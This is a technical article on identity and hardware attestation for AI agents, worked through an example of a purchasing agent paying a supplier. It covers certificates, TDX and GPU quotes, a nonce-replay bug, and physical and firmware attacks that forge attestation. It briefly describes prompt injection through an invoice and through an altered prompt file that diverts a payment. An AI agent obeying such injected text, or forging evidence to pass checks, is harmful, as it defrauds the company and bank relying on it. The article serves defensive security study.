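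An intruder who escapes from a container and takes control of the kernel gains the same powers. Staff at the cloud provider might have them too, because they control the layer beneath the virtual machine. Renewing the certificate every hour helps little against any of these people, because the node agent repeats the same checks on the same compromised machine. A company that wants protection from the machine's administrators needs evidence from hardware that those administrators can't alter.

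### Tokens tied to a key

Once the purchasing agent has its certificate, it has to prove its identity to the bank. With mutual TLS, it presents the certificate to the bank's server as it connects. If it sends an OAuth token, DPoP can tie the token to a key, making it a sender-constrained token.

Kasselman and colleagues add two methods from the WIMSE group that authenticate individual requests. A Workload Proof Token is a short signed statement containing the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash of the agent's identity token. HTTP Message Signatures sign parts of the request, including a hash of its content. Both methods help when a company's gateway ends the agent's TLS connection and opens a new one to the bank. With mutual TLS, the bank then sees the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's, but the token or request still carries the agent's signature.

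A signed request has no built-in link to the connection that carries it, so an attacker may be able to capture and resend it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend giving each request a short lifetime and a named recipient, and checking for repeated identifiers.

Like DPoP, both methods stop a thief who has a token but not the key. An HTTP signature would also expose a gateway that changed the supplier's account number on the way to the bank, because the hash of the content would no longer match. It would not expose P′, which writes the wrong account number into the request before signing it, so the hash and the signature are both correct. P′ can use the key, and that is all any of these methods prove about a sender.

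The program that holds the key may not be the agent. Vega describes setups in which a separate proxy makes the mutual TLS connections for a workload. The bank then has proof that the company's proxy holds a key, but has to trust the proxy to accept payment requests only from the purchasing agent.

This kind of separation can be deliberate. Bu suggests treating the part of an agent that talks to the model as untrusted and keeping the keys in another component, which checks each request against its own rules before signing. An invoice with hidden instructions could not then make the model reveal the key. The instructions could still divert the €18,400 if the component checked only the size of a payment, but it would refuse to sign if it had a list of each supplier's approved account.

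### The case for starting with identity

It makes sense for the IETF's work on agents to begin with certificates, even though a certificate can remain valid through so many changes to an agent. After a bad payment, the bank and the company would first want to know whose agent made it, who gave it permission and how to stop it from paying anyone else. They couldn't learn any of this from a measurement of P, because that measurement is the same for every customer of the vendor.

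*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes what happens when agents don't have individual identifiers. Some platforms host many agents for each customer, and the employee who creates an agent usually has no authority to issue credentials for the services it will use. In practice, all the agents end up sharing one credential, and the service can't distinguish one agent's actions from another's. Kasselman and colleagues want every agent to have exactly one identifier, and they require tamper-evident logs that record the identifier, the action requested, the decision, and the person or system the agent was acting for.

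OAuth tokens can carry that last piece of information to the bank. One field names the purchasing agent and another names, say, the company's treasurer, so the bank can check both. The server that issues the token can also refuse a request until the treasurer approves it through a separate channel, such as a phone notification. If the notification shows the destination account, the treasurer might catch P′ even without attestation.

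Inside the bank, the payment interface can exchange the agent's token for a transaction token, which is valid only for this payment and amount. Someone who found the transaction token in the bank's log files could not use it to request a larger sum.

Short-lived credentials make it simpler to shut an agent out. When the company retires the purchasing agent, it stops renewing the certificate, and access ends when the last credential expires. Carleton's proposal also relies on expiry. The agent exchanges a signed statement from the platform for an access token, and the proposal's example statement lasts five minutes. If the access token lasted an hour, a retired agent could keep working for at most 65 minutes. The intruder had far longer with Drift's tokens, but 65 minutes is still enough to copy a company's support cases. Kasselman and colleagues therefore also provide for warning signals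 between systems, which let a service cut off access before a credential expires.

Identity is also easier to deploy, since SPIRE runs on ordinary machines and many services already accept OAuth tokens. IDPro's *Assembly Required* argues generally for building agent identity from standards organisations already know. Under Carleton's proposal, a service would change only the part of its system that issues tokens. The customer's administrator would approve the platform once, and the service would then accept any agent the platform named, including agents new to the service. Commercial directories offer a related approach. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, for example, gives an AI agent its own entry in a company's directory, alongside its employees' accounts.

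The drawback of this convenience in Carleton's proposal is that the service relies entirely on the platform's statements about each agent, and the draft puts runtime attestation out of scope. The platform's signed statement is also a short-lived bearer credential, so anyone who stole it could use it until it expired. Carleton lists proof of key possession as unfinished work. The draft is exploratory, and Carleton, who works at Anthropic, notes that it does not represent the company's position.

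Sheffer's broader objection to AIMS is that workload identity suits companies that build and run their own programs, but fits less well when they buy or rent agents, which they may have little ability to examine or issue credentials to. The purchasing agent falls in between. The company runs its own copy, so it can issue a certificate and pin a digest, but it depends on the vendor for much of what it knows about the image's contents. If the vendor hosted the agent, the company would need the vendor's cooperation to issue the certificate or pin the digest.

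On balance, starting with identity seems sensible. Companies can add stronger checks to the provisioning step later, and the bank could keep accepting the same kind of certificate. The risk is that banks and other relying parties will assume the stronger checks are already there.

### NIST's project on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also begun work on agent identity. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project of this kind for agents and invited comments until 2 April.

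They asked whether an agent's identity should be tied to specific hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how anyone would enforce this. That comes close to asking whether identity and attestation belong together. But the standards they were considering mostly concern identity and access. The list includes OAuth, SPIFFE and SPIRE, and a protocol for creating and removing accounts across systems, but no standard for remote attestation. The description of SPIRE mentions "workload attestation", but SPIRE uses the term in its own sense.

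NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces that the centre has released a summary of the comments on a new resource hub and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. The page uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".

Booth and colleagues limited the project's first phase to agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. The manufacturing company could apply the resulting guide to the purchasing agent's access to the company's invoices and orders. The bank receives requests from an agent it doesn't run, so it would have to wait for guidance, because the project leaves external agents from untrusted sources to a possible later phase.

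## Remote attestation of a confidential virtual machine with a GPU

SPIRE can tie a certificate to the digest of a container image, but an administrator of the machine or the cloud provider's staff can bypass that check. Suppose the manufacturing company moves the purchasing agent to a confidential virtual machine. It also stops renting a language model and instead runs an open-weight model on an NVIDIA GPU attached to the machine. The bank wants evidence about this setup from hardware that the cloud provider's staff can't alter.

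A cloud server runs many virtual machines under a hypervisor, a program that starts them and divides the server's memory among them. The hypervisor can ordinarily read and change anything in that memory, but Intel TDX prevents this for confidential virtual machines. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), a technical review based on public documents and source code, the processor encrypts each confidential virtual machine's memory with a separate key that software cannot read. An Intel-signed program called the TDX Module takes over the parts of memory management that would otherwise give the hypervisor access. The hypervisor still starts the virtual machine, so the company using it needs a way to find out what the hypervisor started.

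### The launch measurement and the extend rule

To start the machine, the hypervisor loads the virtual firmware, which runs first and loads the operating system. The TDX Module hashes this firmware in 256-byte blocks, together with each block's address in memory, and stores the resulting 48-byte SHA-384 hash in a register called MRTD (Measurement of Trust Domain). Once the hypervisor declares the initial memory complete, nobody can change MRTD while the machine runs.

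The firmware then loads the operating system's kernel, and the kernel loads everything else. TDX provides four more registers for this later software, RTMR[0] to RTMR[3], which all start at zero. Software inside the virtual machine cannot write a value of its choice into them. It can only extend them:

new register = H(old register || measurement)

Here H is SHA-384 and || means joining two strings end to end. Suppose the firmware measures the kernel (k), then a small starting file system that the kernel needs (i), then the boot parameters (b), and extends RTMR[1] each time:

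- R₁ = H(0 || k)
- R₂ = H(R₁ || i)
- R₃ = H(R₂ || b)

RTMR[1] ends at R₃. If an intruder has altered the starting file system, the second and third steps give R₂′ and R₃′ instead of R₂ and R₃. The altered software can extend the register again, but to hide itself it would need a value x for which H(R₃′ || x) equals R₃, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. A program can therefore add misleading entries after it loads but cannot remove the record of its own loading. This protection requires each component to measure the next one before running it, so the chain must begin with firmware that the TDX Module has measured.

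The order matters too, because measuring i before k would give a different final value. A single register can stand for a long list of components, but a verifier can't recover the list from it, so the machine also sends an event log, an ordinary file that lists the measurements in order. The verifier applies the extend rule to the log and compares the result with the register. An intruder can edit the log, but the result will then no longer match the register.

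The extend rule comes from the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), usually a separate chip on the motherboard. An industry alliance that included IBM, Intel and Microsoft began work on the TPM in 1999, and its successor, the Trusted Computing Group, took over in 2003. A TPM produces a signed statement, called a quote, by signing a digest of selected registers together with a value that the caller supplies. The history of the method in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) includes a 2004 design by Sailer and colleagues for measuring files on a running system, and a 2016 system by Schear and colleagues for attesting cloud machines continuously.

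A TPM does not hide the machine's memory from its operator, and an attacker with physical access may be able to tamper with the wires between the TPM and the processor. *SoK* (2022), a survey of trusted execution environments, cites such attacks as the reason some designs keep their measurements on the processor chip.

### From registers to signed evidence

When the purchasing agent asks for a payment, the bank's verifier can obtain evidence as follows:

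1. The verifier sends an unpredictable nonce n.
2. A program in the virtual machine asks the TDX Module for a report and passes n along. The report has a 64-byte field for such a value, called the report data.
3. The processor adds version information about itself and the TDX Module. It then protects the report with a checksum made from a secret key that only this processor can use, so nobody can check the report from another machine.
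4. The Quoting Enclave, an Intel program that runs in an isolated area on the same server, verifies the checksum and signs the report with the attestation key. The signed report is again called a quote.
5. The virtual machine sends the quote to the verifier.

The verifier has never seen this attestation key, so it checks the key through a chain of certificates. When the cloud provider sets up the server, it registers the server with Intel, and Intel issues a certificate for a key specific to that hardware. A second Intel program on the server uses the hardware's key to certify the attestation key. The verifier can check the quote with the attestation key, the attestation key with the hardware's key, and the hardware's key with Intel's certificate authority. These checks depend on the attestation key staying secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign any measurements.

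After checking the signatures, the verifier confirms that the report data contains n, that Intel has not revoked any key in the chain, and that the registers match the reference values. It must also check the component versions. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) explains that Intel gives each component a security version number, so a verifier can reject a genuine server that still has an old flaw. Intel leaves customers to judge the rest of the report by their own policy.

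Software inside the virtual machine supplies the report data, which the processor does not interpret. The data can include a nonce, or a hash of a public key to bind the evidence to a connection. Sardar (2026) lists seven candidate values and combinations. The quote shows that software in a machine with these measurements supplied these 64 bytes, so their meaning depends on that software. If P′ were running in the machine, it could supply the bank's nonce as easily as P could, and the bank could detect the substitution only from the measurements.

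In AMD SEV-SNP, a security processor inside the AMD chip hashes the virtual machine's initial memory into one launch measurement. It then uses a key that AMD certifies to sign a report containing that measurement and 64 bytes of report data. The report also includes server settings, such as whether each processor core runs two programs at once, which can make it easier for one program to spy on the other.

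SEV-SNP has no counterpart to TDX's four runtime registers, so an operator who wants to record software loaded after launch usually adds a virtual TPM, a program that imitates a TPM inside the protected machine. Microsoft's Azure also uses a virtual TPM with TDX. According to Intel's documentation, Azure passes on TDX quotes through a paravisor, a layer of software between the hypervisor and the customer's operating system. The verifier first checks the TDX quote, which covers the virtual TPM's key, and then uses that key to check the virtual TPM's quote.

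### The GPU's separate report

The TDX quote covers the processor and the virtual machine's software, but not the GPU, where the company's model runs. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) describes how NVIDIA's H100 starts only firmware it has verified, then provides separate evidence of its own state. The H100's confidential mode needs a host with TDX or SEV-SNP.

NVIDIA has not published the full design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) pieces together parts of it from patents, talks and experiments on a server with eight H100s. A security engine on the GPU apparently produces the report, which is signed with an attestation key derived from identities built into the silicon. The GPU and its driver in the virtual machine agree on a shared secret, from which they derive the keys that encrypt the data passing between them.

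The bank's verifier therefore receives two signed statements, one with a certificate chain to Intel and the other with a chain to NVIDIA. Both could be valid even if the GPU belonged to a different machine. One remedy is for software in the virtual machine to check the GPU's report and refuse to load the model if the check fails. The bank can rely on this if the TDX measurements cover that software.

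The protection also depends on the GPU's generation. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the NVLink connections between GPUs, while the newer B100 encrypts both. A verifier that accepts any genuine NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode would not distinguish between the two.

The GPU's report doesn't identify the model, because the weights are data that the virtual machine sends to the GPU after start-up. If the bank or the company wants evidence about the model, the virtual machine has to hash the weights file and extend one of its own registers with the result.

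### A change at launch and a change afterwards

The company builds a read-only disk image that contains P. It hashes the disk block by block and combines the hashes into a single root hash, which it puts in the boot parameters. Linux can check each block against the root hash as it reads the disk. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) combines this mechanism with the TDX registers to detect tampering with an operating system image.

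Suppose an intruder replaces P with P′ in the stored image. If they don't update the root hash, Linux rejects the changed blocks and the agent doesn't start. If they do update it, the agent starts, but the boot parameters are now b′ instead of b, so RTMR[1] ends at H(R₂ || b′). Every signature in the quote is still valid, but the verifier finds the wrong value in RTMR[1], so the bank doesn't pay.

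The company's staff keep the agent's prompt in a text file on an ordinary writable disk so they can change it without rebuilding the image. P reads this file each morning. This time the intruder leaves P alone and adds a line to the file with a new account number for the pump supplier. The agent sends €18,400 to the wrong account, but the quote still matches every reference value because the firmware, kernel, boot parameters and program are unchanged and nothing has measured the prompt.

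Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can close this gap. It hashes a file before a program reads it, adds an entry with the hash to a log, and extends a register with a hash of that entry. IMA was designed for TPM registers, but Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* describes Linux kernel changes that make it extend a TDX runtime register instead.

If the company has IMA extend RTMR[2], the register's value becomes H(R || p) for the approved prompt and H(R || p′) for the altered one, where R is the value just before P opens the file and p and p′ are the hashes of the two log entries. The verifier finds the altered file's hash in the log and sees that it is not on the approved list. If the intruder edits the log to show the approved hash, replaying the log produces H(R || p), which does not match the H(R || p′) in the signed quote.

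| Register | What it covers here | P′ on the disk, IMA off | Altered prompt, IMA off | Altered prompt, IMA on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Virtual firmware | Same | Same | Same |
| RTMR[0] | Firmware settings | Same | Same | Same |
| RTMR[1] | Kernel, starting file system, boot parameters | Differs | Same | Same |
| RTMR[2] | Files that IMA measures | Same | Same | Differs |
| RTMR[3] | Unused | Same | Same | Same |

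With IMA on, the verifier has to check the log against RTMR[2] and then check each log entry. It can't compare RTMR[2] with one fixed reference value, because a running system may open the same files in a different order on different days, which changes the register's final value even if every file is approved.

The company also has to configure which files IMA measures. The built-in "tcb" policy covers every program that runs, but it covers other files only if the administrator account opens them. If P runs under an ordinary user account, as is good practice, this policy does not cover the prompt file. It may also miss an agent's Python script, because the interpreter reads the script as an ordinary file. Intel calls the built-in policies too coarse for this kind of use and points to custom rules, which could specify the folder that holds the agent's prompts and scripts.

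IMA would not help if P fetched the prompt from a database over the network, because there would be no file to measure. P could instead hash the prompt and extend a register with the hash before using the prompt. The bank could trust that hash as long as the quote showed that P was unmodified. The dstack design does something similar with RTMR[3], which records the configuration and key of a helper program. Intel also warns that its IMA changes may never be merged into the standard Linux kernel, so the company running P might have to maintain a modified kernel.

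### What matching evidence leaves open

A hash identifies P's bytes but doesn't rule out bugs in them. A serious bug might let an intruder run code inside P while it processes an invoice. This code would exist only in memory, so IMA would have no file to measure and no register would change. TDX would not keep the intruder out, since it protects the virtual machine from the server around it. That protection would also prevent the hypervisor from inspecting the virtual machine to find the intruder's code.

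The machine's state can also change right after it signs the quote, and frequent checks shorten the time such a change can go unnoticed. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) attests AI agents on scientific computing systems every second. It reports an overhead of 1.1% with 10 agents and 4.0% with 500, on a mixed workload. But an agent can make a large payment in less than a second, so the bank would still want a check just before it releases the money.

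The quote also doesn't identify the company. TDX reports have fields for an owner's identity and configuration, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes, but whoever creates the virtual machine fills them in, so a stranger can copy the company's value. Identifying the data centre that holds the machine requires further evidence, which is the subject of *Proof of Cloud*.

TDX does not guarantee availability, because the hypervisor can always refuse to run the machine. The evidence is also useful only if the bank can interpret it. The bank learns very little from six correct hashes if it doesn't know which software they represent. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) stresses that a relying party has to understand both the claim about the platform and the identity of the code.

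### What it costs to run

Confidential mode slows a model mainly because the processor and GPU have to encrypt the data they exchange. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads with confidential mode on and off, using a server with TDX and eight B200 GPUs. A large model lost about 1.5% of its output speed when spread across four GPUs and about 3% across eight. A smaller model running on a single GPU with standard serving software lost 34% to 39%.

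They traced much of the slowdown to the instructions that the processor sends to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test the software sent roughly 185 instructions for each step of text generation, which added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Sending the instructions as one batch avoids most of this delay. The 34–39% loss occurred instead because confidential mode made the GPU wait while the processor collected each new piece of text. Normally the GPU works on the next piece during that time. After a software patch, another model running on a single GPU showed almost no loss in most tests, although there was still a 6.5% loss with one combination of input and output length.

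Both work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from low figures, but they published the unfavourable results too. These include a 14% loss on eight GPUs when the model wrote 256 tokens (pieces of words) per request, compared with about 1% when it wrote 2,048. The purchasing agent reads an invoice and writes a short payment instruction, so its loss would probably be closer to 14%.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger slowdowns on a rented Google Cloud machine with one H100. In confidential mode, users waited 22% longer for the first token from a small model and 28% longer from a larger one. Total output fell by 15.0% and 17.5%, respectively. The paper gives these drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the confidential figure instead of the normal one. The larger model also reached its limit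 at about 32 simultaneous requests, instead of the usual 40 or so. Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the two studies comes from the older GPU and how much from software that Asad and Grunseid would have patched.

Neither study timed attestation, but *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) timed it for Omega, a research platform for agents. Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Attesting a user's input and the agent's output added about 0.2 seconds. The first three checks would take 25.5 seconds if they ran one after another. That delay is acceptable before a company pays an invoice but too long for a customer waiting in a live chat.

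Omega's developers suggest caching attestation reports to reduce the delay, which makes sense for a model that rarely changes. But a cached report can't contain a nonce the bank has just picked, so the bank would need some other assurance that the machine's state hasn't changed since the report was made.

### A verifier that did not compare the nonce

Even when the machine signs the right nonce, the verifier has to compare it with the nonce it sent. Project Veraison is an open-source verifier that follows the RATS architecture and serves as a reference for people who build their own. It has a separate module for each type of evidence. Sokolov found that the modules for two types of TPM evidence checked the signature and the registers but not the nonce in the quote.

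Suppose the company ran the purchasing agent on an ordinary server with a TPM, and the bank used Veraison. On Monday the server runs P, and an intruder records one of its quotes. On Tuesday the intruder installs P′. The bank sends a new nonce, and the intruder answers with Monday's quote. The signature is genuine and the registers match the reference values, so Veraison reports that the machine is in an approved state. It also copies Tuesday's nonce into its signed result, and the bank would naturally take that to mean somebody had checked the nonce.

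Sokolov demonstrated the flaw with an emulated TPM. The verifier gave a quote a favourable result in the session it was made for, and again in a later session with a different nonce. The mistake is in the verifier's code, so using an emulator doesn't weaken the finding. He ran only one of the two TPM modules and found the omission in the other by reading its source. The modules he read for SEV-SNP, Arm CCA and one other platform do compare the nonce. A company that used SEV-SNP for the launch and a virtual TPM for later files could still accept a replayed quote if it passed the TPM quotes to one of the faulty modules.

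The fix adds one line to the module to make the quote's nonce available to Veraison's policy rules. It also adds a short policy that compares this nonce with the session's nonce. With both changes in place, the replayed quote failed and the fresh one still passed.

Sokolov reported the problem to the project on 28 June 2026. On 10 July, a contributor proposed a change that makes the nonce available and adds tests for replayed quotes. A maintainer approved the change, but Sokolov does not report that the project has merged it. The change does not include the policy that makes the comparison, so operators who use the TPM modules would have to add that policy themselves.

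Keylime, another open-source system that attests machines through their TPMs, had a different mistake that also let attackers reuse old quotes. In one mode, its verifier sent the same challenge every time, according to Corgea's *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks*. An attacker with full control of a machine could collect valid quotes and use them after tampering with the software. A company can test its own verifier for either mistake by checking whether it accepts yesterday's quote.

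## Stolen attestation keys

A verifier that compares the nonce and checks every register can still accept a false quote if someone signed it with a stolen attestation key.

An intruder with a copy of the attestation key can run P′ on a computer without a TEE. When the bank sends its nonce, the intruder writes a report containing the nonce, the reference values for P and the newest version numbers, and signs it with the stolen key. The bank's verifier finds a valid signature, a certificate chain leading to the chip maker, a fresh nonce and approved measurements. It reports that P is running on genuine hardware, so the bank pays.

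A verifier can't tell from a quote whether it came from a TEE or from a forger who has the attestation key, just as it can't tell from a signature whether P or P′ signed when both can use the agent's key. Execution-based trust therefore also depends on a secret key, although the chip maker certifies this one.

A verifier that accepts any genuine chip will also accept a key taken from any genuine chip. An intruder can therefore buy a server and take the key from its chip, without touching the company's machine.

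In *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, Sardar (2026) names Foreshadow, a 2018 attack on Intel processors, as one way to get an attestation key. Sardar warns that a thief could use the key to divert connections to a compromised machine. In 2025, researchers published three attacks on server chips, each requiring only cheap equipment.

### Three attacks on encrypted memory

Somebody who taps the wires between a TEE's processor and its memory chips sees only ciphertext, but the strength of this protection depends on the kind of encryption. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older TEE that isolates a single program, first ran on PC processors. Those processors encrypted data differently on every write and could detect altered or outdated memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up these protections on servers to raise the amount of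 encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

Server chips from Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption instead. The ciphertext depends only on the key k, the memory address a and the data m:

c = E(k, a, m)

If the same data is written to the same address again, the same ciphertext appears on the wires. An observer can't decrypt it directly but can recognise repetitions, and repetitions during a cryptographic calculation can reveal the secret in use. The processor also can't reliably detect when someone substitutes one piece of ciphertext for another.

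All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. WireTap's interposer only observes memory traffic. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used it to extract the attestation key from an Intel server with SGX. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the key took less than 45 minutes.

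Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with memory traffic. Its interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which gives the attacker access to memory the processor should protect. KU Leuven reports that the attack costs under €50 and leaves no trace. Some of the same researchers published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024. Intel and AMD fixed it in software, but Battering RAM worked despite those fixes.

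Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the type in current servers, and extracted a more powerful key. This was the chip's hardware key, which an Intel program uses to certify attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. Chuang and colleagues used it to certify their own attestation keys, which let them sign arbitrary SGX and TDX reports. The server they attacked had all of Intel's updates and the best status that Intel's attestation service gives.

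| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Intel SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon, DDR4 | Intel SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, DDR5 |
| Access | Physical access to the server | Physical access to the motherboard | Physical access and control of the operating system's kernel |
| Reported cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
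| Result | SGX attestation key | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory; AMD acknowledges a risk to the secrecy and integrity of SEV-SNP machines | Intel hardware key and forged quotes; signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |
| GPU attestation | No attack reported | No attack reported | Passed NVIDIA's check with another computer's evidence |

Earlier work had estimated that such a set-up cost around $170,000, so companies could dismiss physical attacks as a laboratory exercise. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

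The GPU attack works without a flaw in NVIDIA's chip because the bank relies on software in the confidential virtual machine to confirm that the processor's report and the GPU's report come from the same computer. An attacker with a forged TDX quote can claim to run that software without running it, then attach a genuine GPU report from someone else's computer. Chuang and colleagues did this with dstack, a toolkit for running containers under TDX. They passed NVIDIA's attestation while running two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection.

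On AMD, SEV-SNP keeps its attestation key out of main memory, so an interposer can't read it there, but programs in a confidential virtual machine keep their own keys in that memory. Chuang and colleagues used the attack to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, even though the chip had a newer feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor. The intruder could similarly target the purchasing agent's private key and use it to sign as the company without forging any measurement.

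Chuang and colleagues also showed on Intel hardware that an attacker doesn't always need a stolen attestation key. Secret, a blockchain network that runs private contracts inside SGX, shares one master key among all the machines that validate its transactions. The researchers took a private key from one machine's SGX-protected memory and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's data.

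### Why the chip makers call this out of scope

Neither Intel nor AMD treated the attacks as flaws to repair. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that its server encryption offers limited secrecy against someone with physical access and no protection against tampering or replay, as it had stated in 2021. It declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel kept the same position for DDR5 in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks fall outside SEV-SNP's threat model, the list of attackers a product is meant to resist. It had given the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its reply to the Battering RAM team.

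Intel recommended an optional mode on newer Xeons that adds an integrity check to encrypted memory. This can help against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. Intel doesn't claim that the mode stops an interposer that only reads memory traffic.

The chip makers had published these limits in advance. A general-purpose server chip that resists physical tampering would probably be slower or protect less memory. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the machine's operator, who has physical access to it. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes Moore, a security researcher with three decades of experience, who was surprised that Intel and AMD exclude physical access "when it’s the entire point". The article counts more than a dozen organisations whose assurances about TEEs were confusing,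 misleading or false.

Whether the exclusion is acceptable depends on what the relying party knows about the site where the servers run. The manufacturing company chose its cloud provider and can read the provider's security audits. It mainly wants protection from staff who administer the servers remotely and from intruders who take over the hypervisor, and few of these people can open a server. The chip makers' threat model therefore fits the company's needs reasonably well.

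The bank sees only a quote, which ordinarily doesn't show whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or in the intruder's garage, so the bank can't tell whether the chip makers' assumption holds. The problem is clearer still in some blockchain networks, where anyone can join with a machine kept anywhere if its attestation passes. BuilderNet, which uses TDX to keep the operators who assemble Ethereum transactions honest, was among the systems that Chuang and colleagues attacked. Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of users undetected.

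Intel sensibly advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, but the bank needs evidence about the premises to do so. Some operators build such checks themselves. Meta told the reporter that WhatsApp's servers have extra protections that would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating them, though it did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD chip.

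### What revocation and patches achieved

TEE.fail set up a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. In November 2025 Intel added the key to its certificate revocation list, a signed list of certificates that verifiers should no longer accept. A verifier with the new list should reject the bot's quotes, but one with an old copy will still accept them, as does the sample verification tool that came with the bot. Intel therefore asked everyone who checks SGX or TDX quotes to download the list again.

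Revocation worked here because the researchers had made the bot public. If a thief quietly used a key for a few payments, Intel would have much less evidence to act on, since the forged quotes would look genuine. Revoking one key also doesn't stop an attacker from buying another server. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update, which changes a processor's built-in instructions, cannot alter the memory encryption on current chips.

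Firmware flaws are more dangerous in one respect, because an operator may be able to exploit them without opening the server, but chip makers can usually fix them. *Fabricked* (2026) describes one in AMD SEV-SNP. When a server starts, AMD's security processor sets up a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The start-up firmware, which the cloud operator controls, could misdirect the processor's writes to this table so that it never took proper effect. The hypervisor could then tamper with a protected machine and obtain forged attestation reports. The attack undermined the processor that produces the reports and, as far as its description shows, did not steal a hardware key.

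Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports a 100% success rate for the attack. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), published in April, credits three researchers at ETH Zurich and rates the flaw's severity 5.9 out of 10. AMD had released fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) stated in April that Google had already applied the mitigation.

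A verifier can check for this repair because AMD lists the minimum firmware version that each patched processor should report. A bank that enforces these minimums will reject an unpatched server. The attestation key also changes with each security update, so an old key should not pass for one from the new version. This check does not protect against TEE.fail, which extracted its key from a fully updated machine.

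Verifiers also have to keep raising the minimum versions they accept. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on the same routing system. The attack redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, and again allows forged reports. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026), Mior requires control of both the hypervisor and the server's BIOS, and AMD's fix dates from August 2026. A verifier that still used April's minimum versions could have accepted servers without that fix.

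AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a way to run unauthorised code on the security processor. AMD says the attack requires physical access and lies outside its threat model, but it released firmware updates anyway as an extra precaution. AMD evidently doesn't decide whether to fix a flaw based on its threat model alone, and it may matter more whether firmware can fix the flaw.

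Intel's record with TDX is similar. CRN's *Intel*, a news report, describes a five-month review with Google that found five flaws, all since fixed. The worst would have let an untrusted operator defeat TDX completely. In an earlier review with Microsoft, Intel confirmed six flaws, three of which let attackers break TDX's central protections by forging attestation data or taking over the TDX Module.

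### TEE Anchor

Nobody can patch the memory encryption on existing chips, so the bank needs to know who looks after the machine. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that an organisation issue certificates for the servers in its care. The organisation's name and signature then support the hardware evidence, so the bank uses identity-based trust to decide which execution-based evidence to rely on.

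The design uses a number unique to each processor. For SGX and TDX, Intel includes this number in the certificate for the chip's hardware key. SEV-SNP and Arm CCA put theirs in the attestation report. Suppose the cloud provider that hosts the purchasing agent adopts TEE Anchor. It registers a server as follows:

1. An administrator obtains the chip maker's certificate or an attestation report from the server and checks it against the chip maker's root certificate.
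2. The administrator reads the chip's number from it.
3. The provider puts the number and the type of TEE into a new certificate, signs it with a key under its own certification authority, and publishes it.

When the bank later receives evidence from the agent, its verifier first runs the usual attestation checks. It then validates the provider's certificate and compares the chip number in it with the one in the hardware evidence. It accepts the evidence only if the numbers match.

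The intruder who took a key from a server they bought can copy the provider's certificate, because it is public, but it contains the number of a chip in the provider's data centre. Intel's certificate for the stolen key contains the number of the intruder's chip, and the intruder can't change it without Intel's signature. The two numbers differ, so the bank refuses. For SEV-SNP, a careful verifier would also compare the number in the report with the one in AMD's certificate, because someone with a stolen AMD attestation key could write any number into the report.

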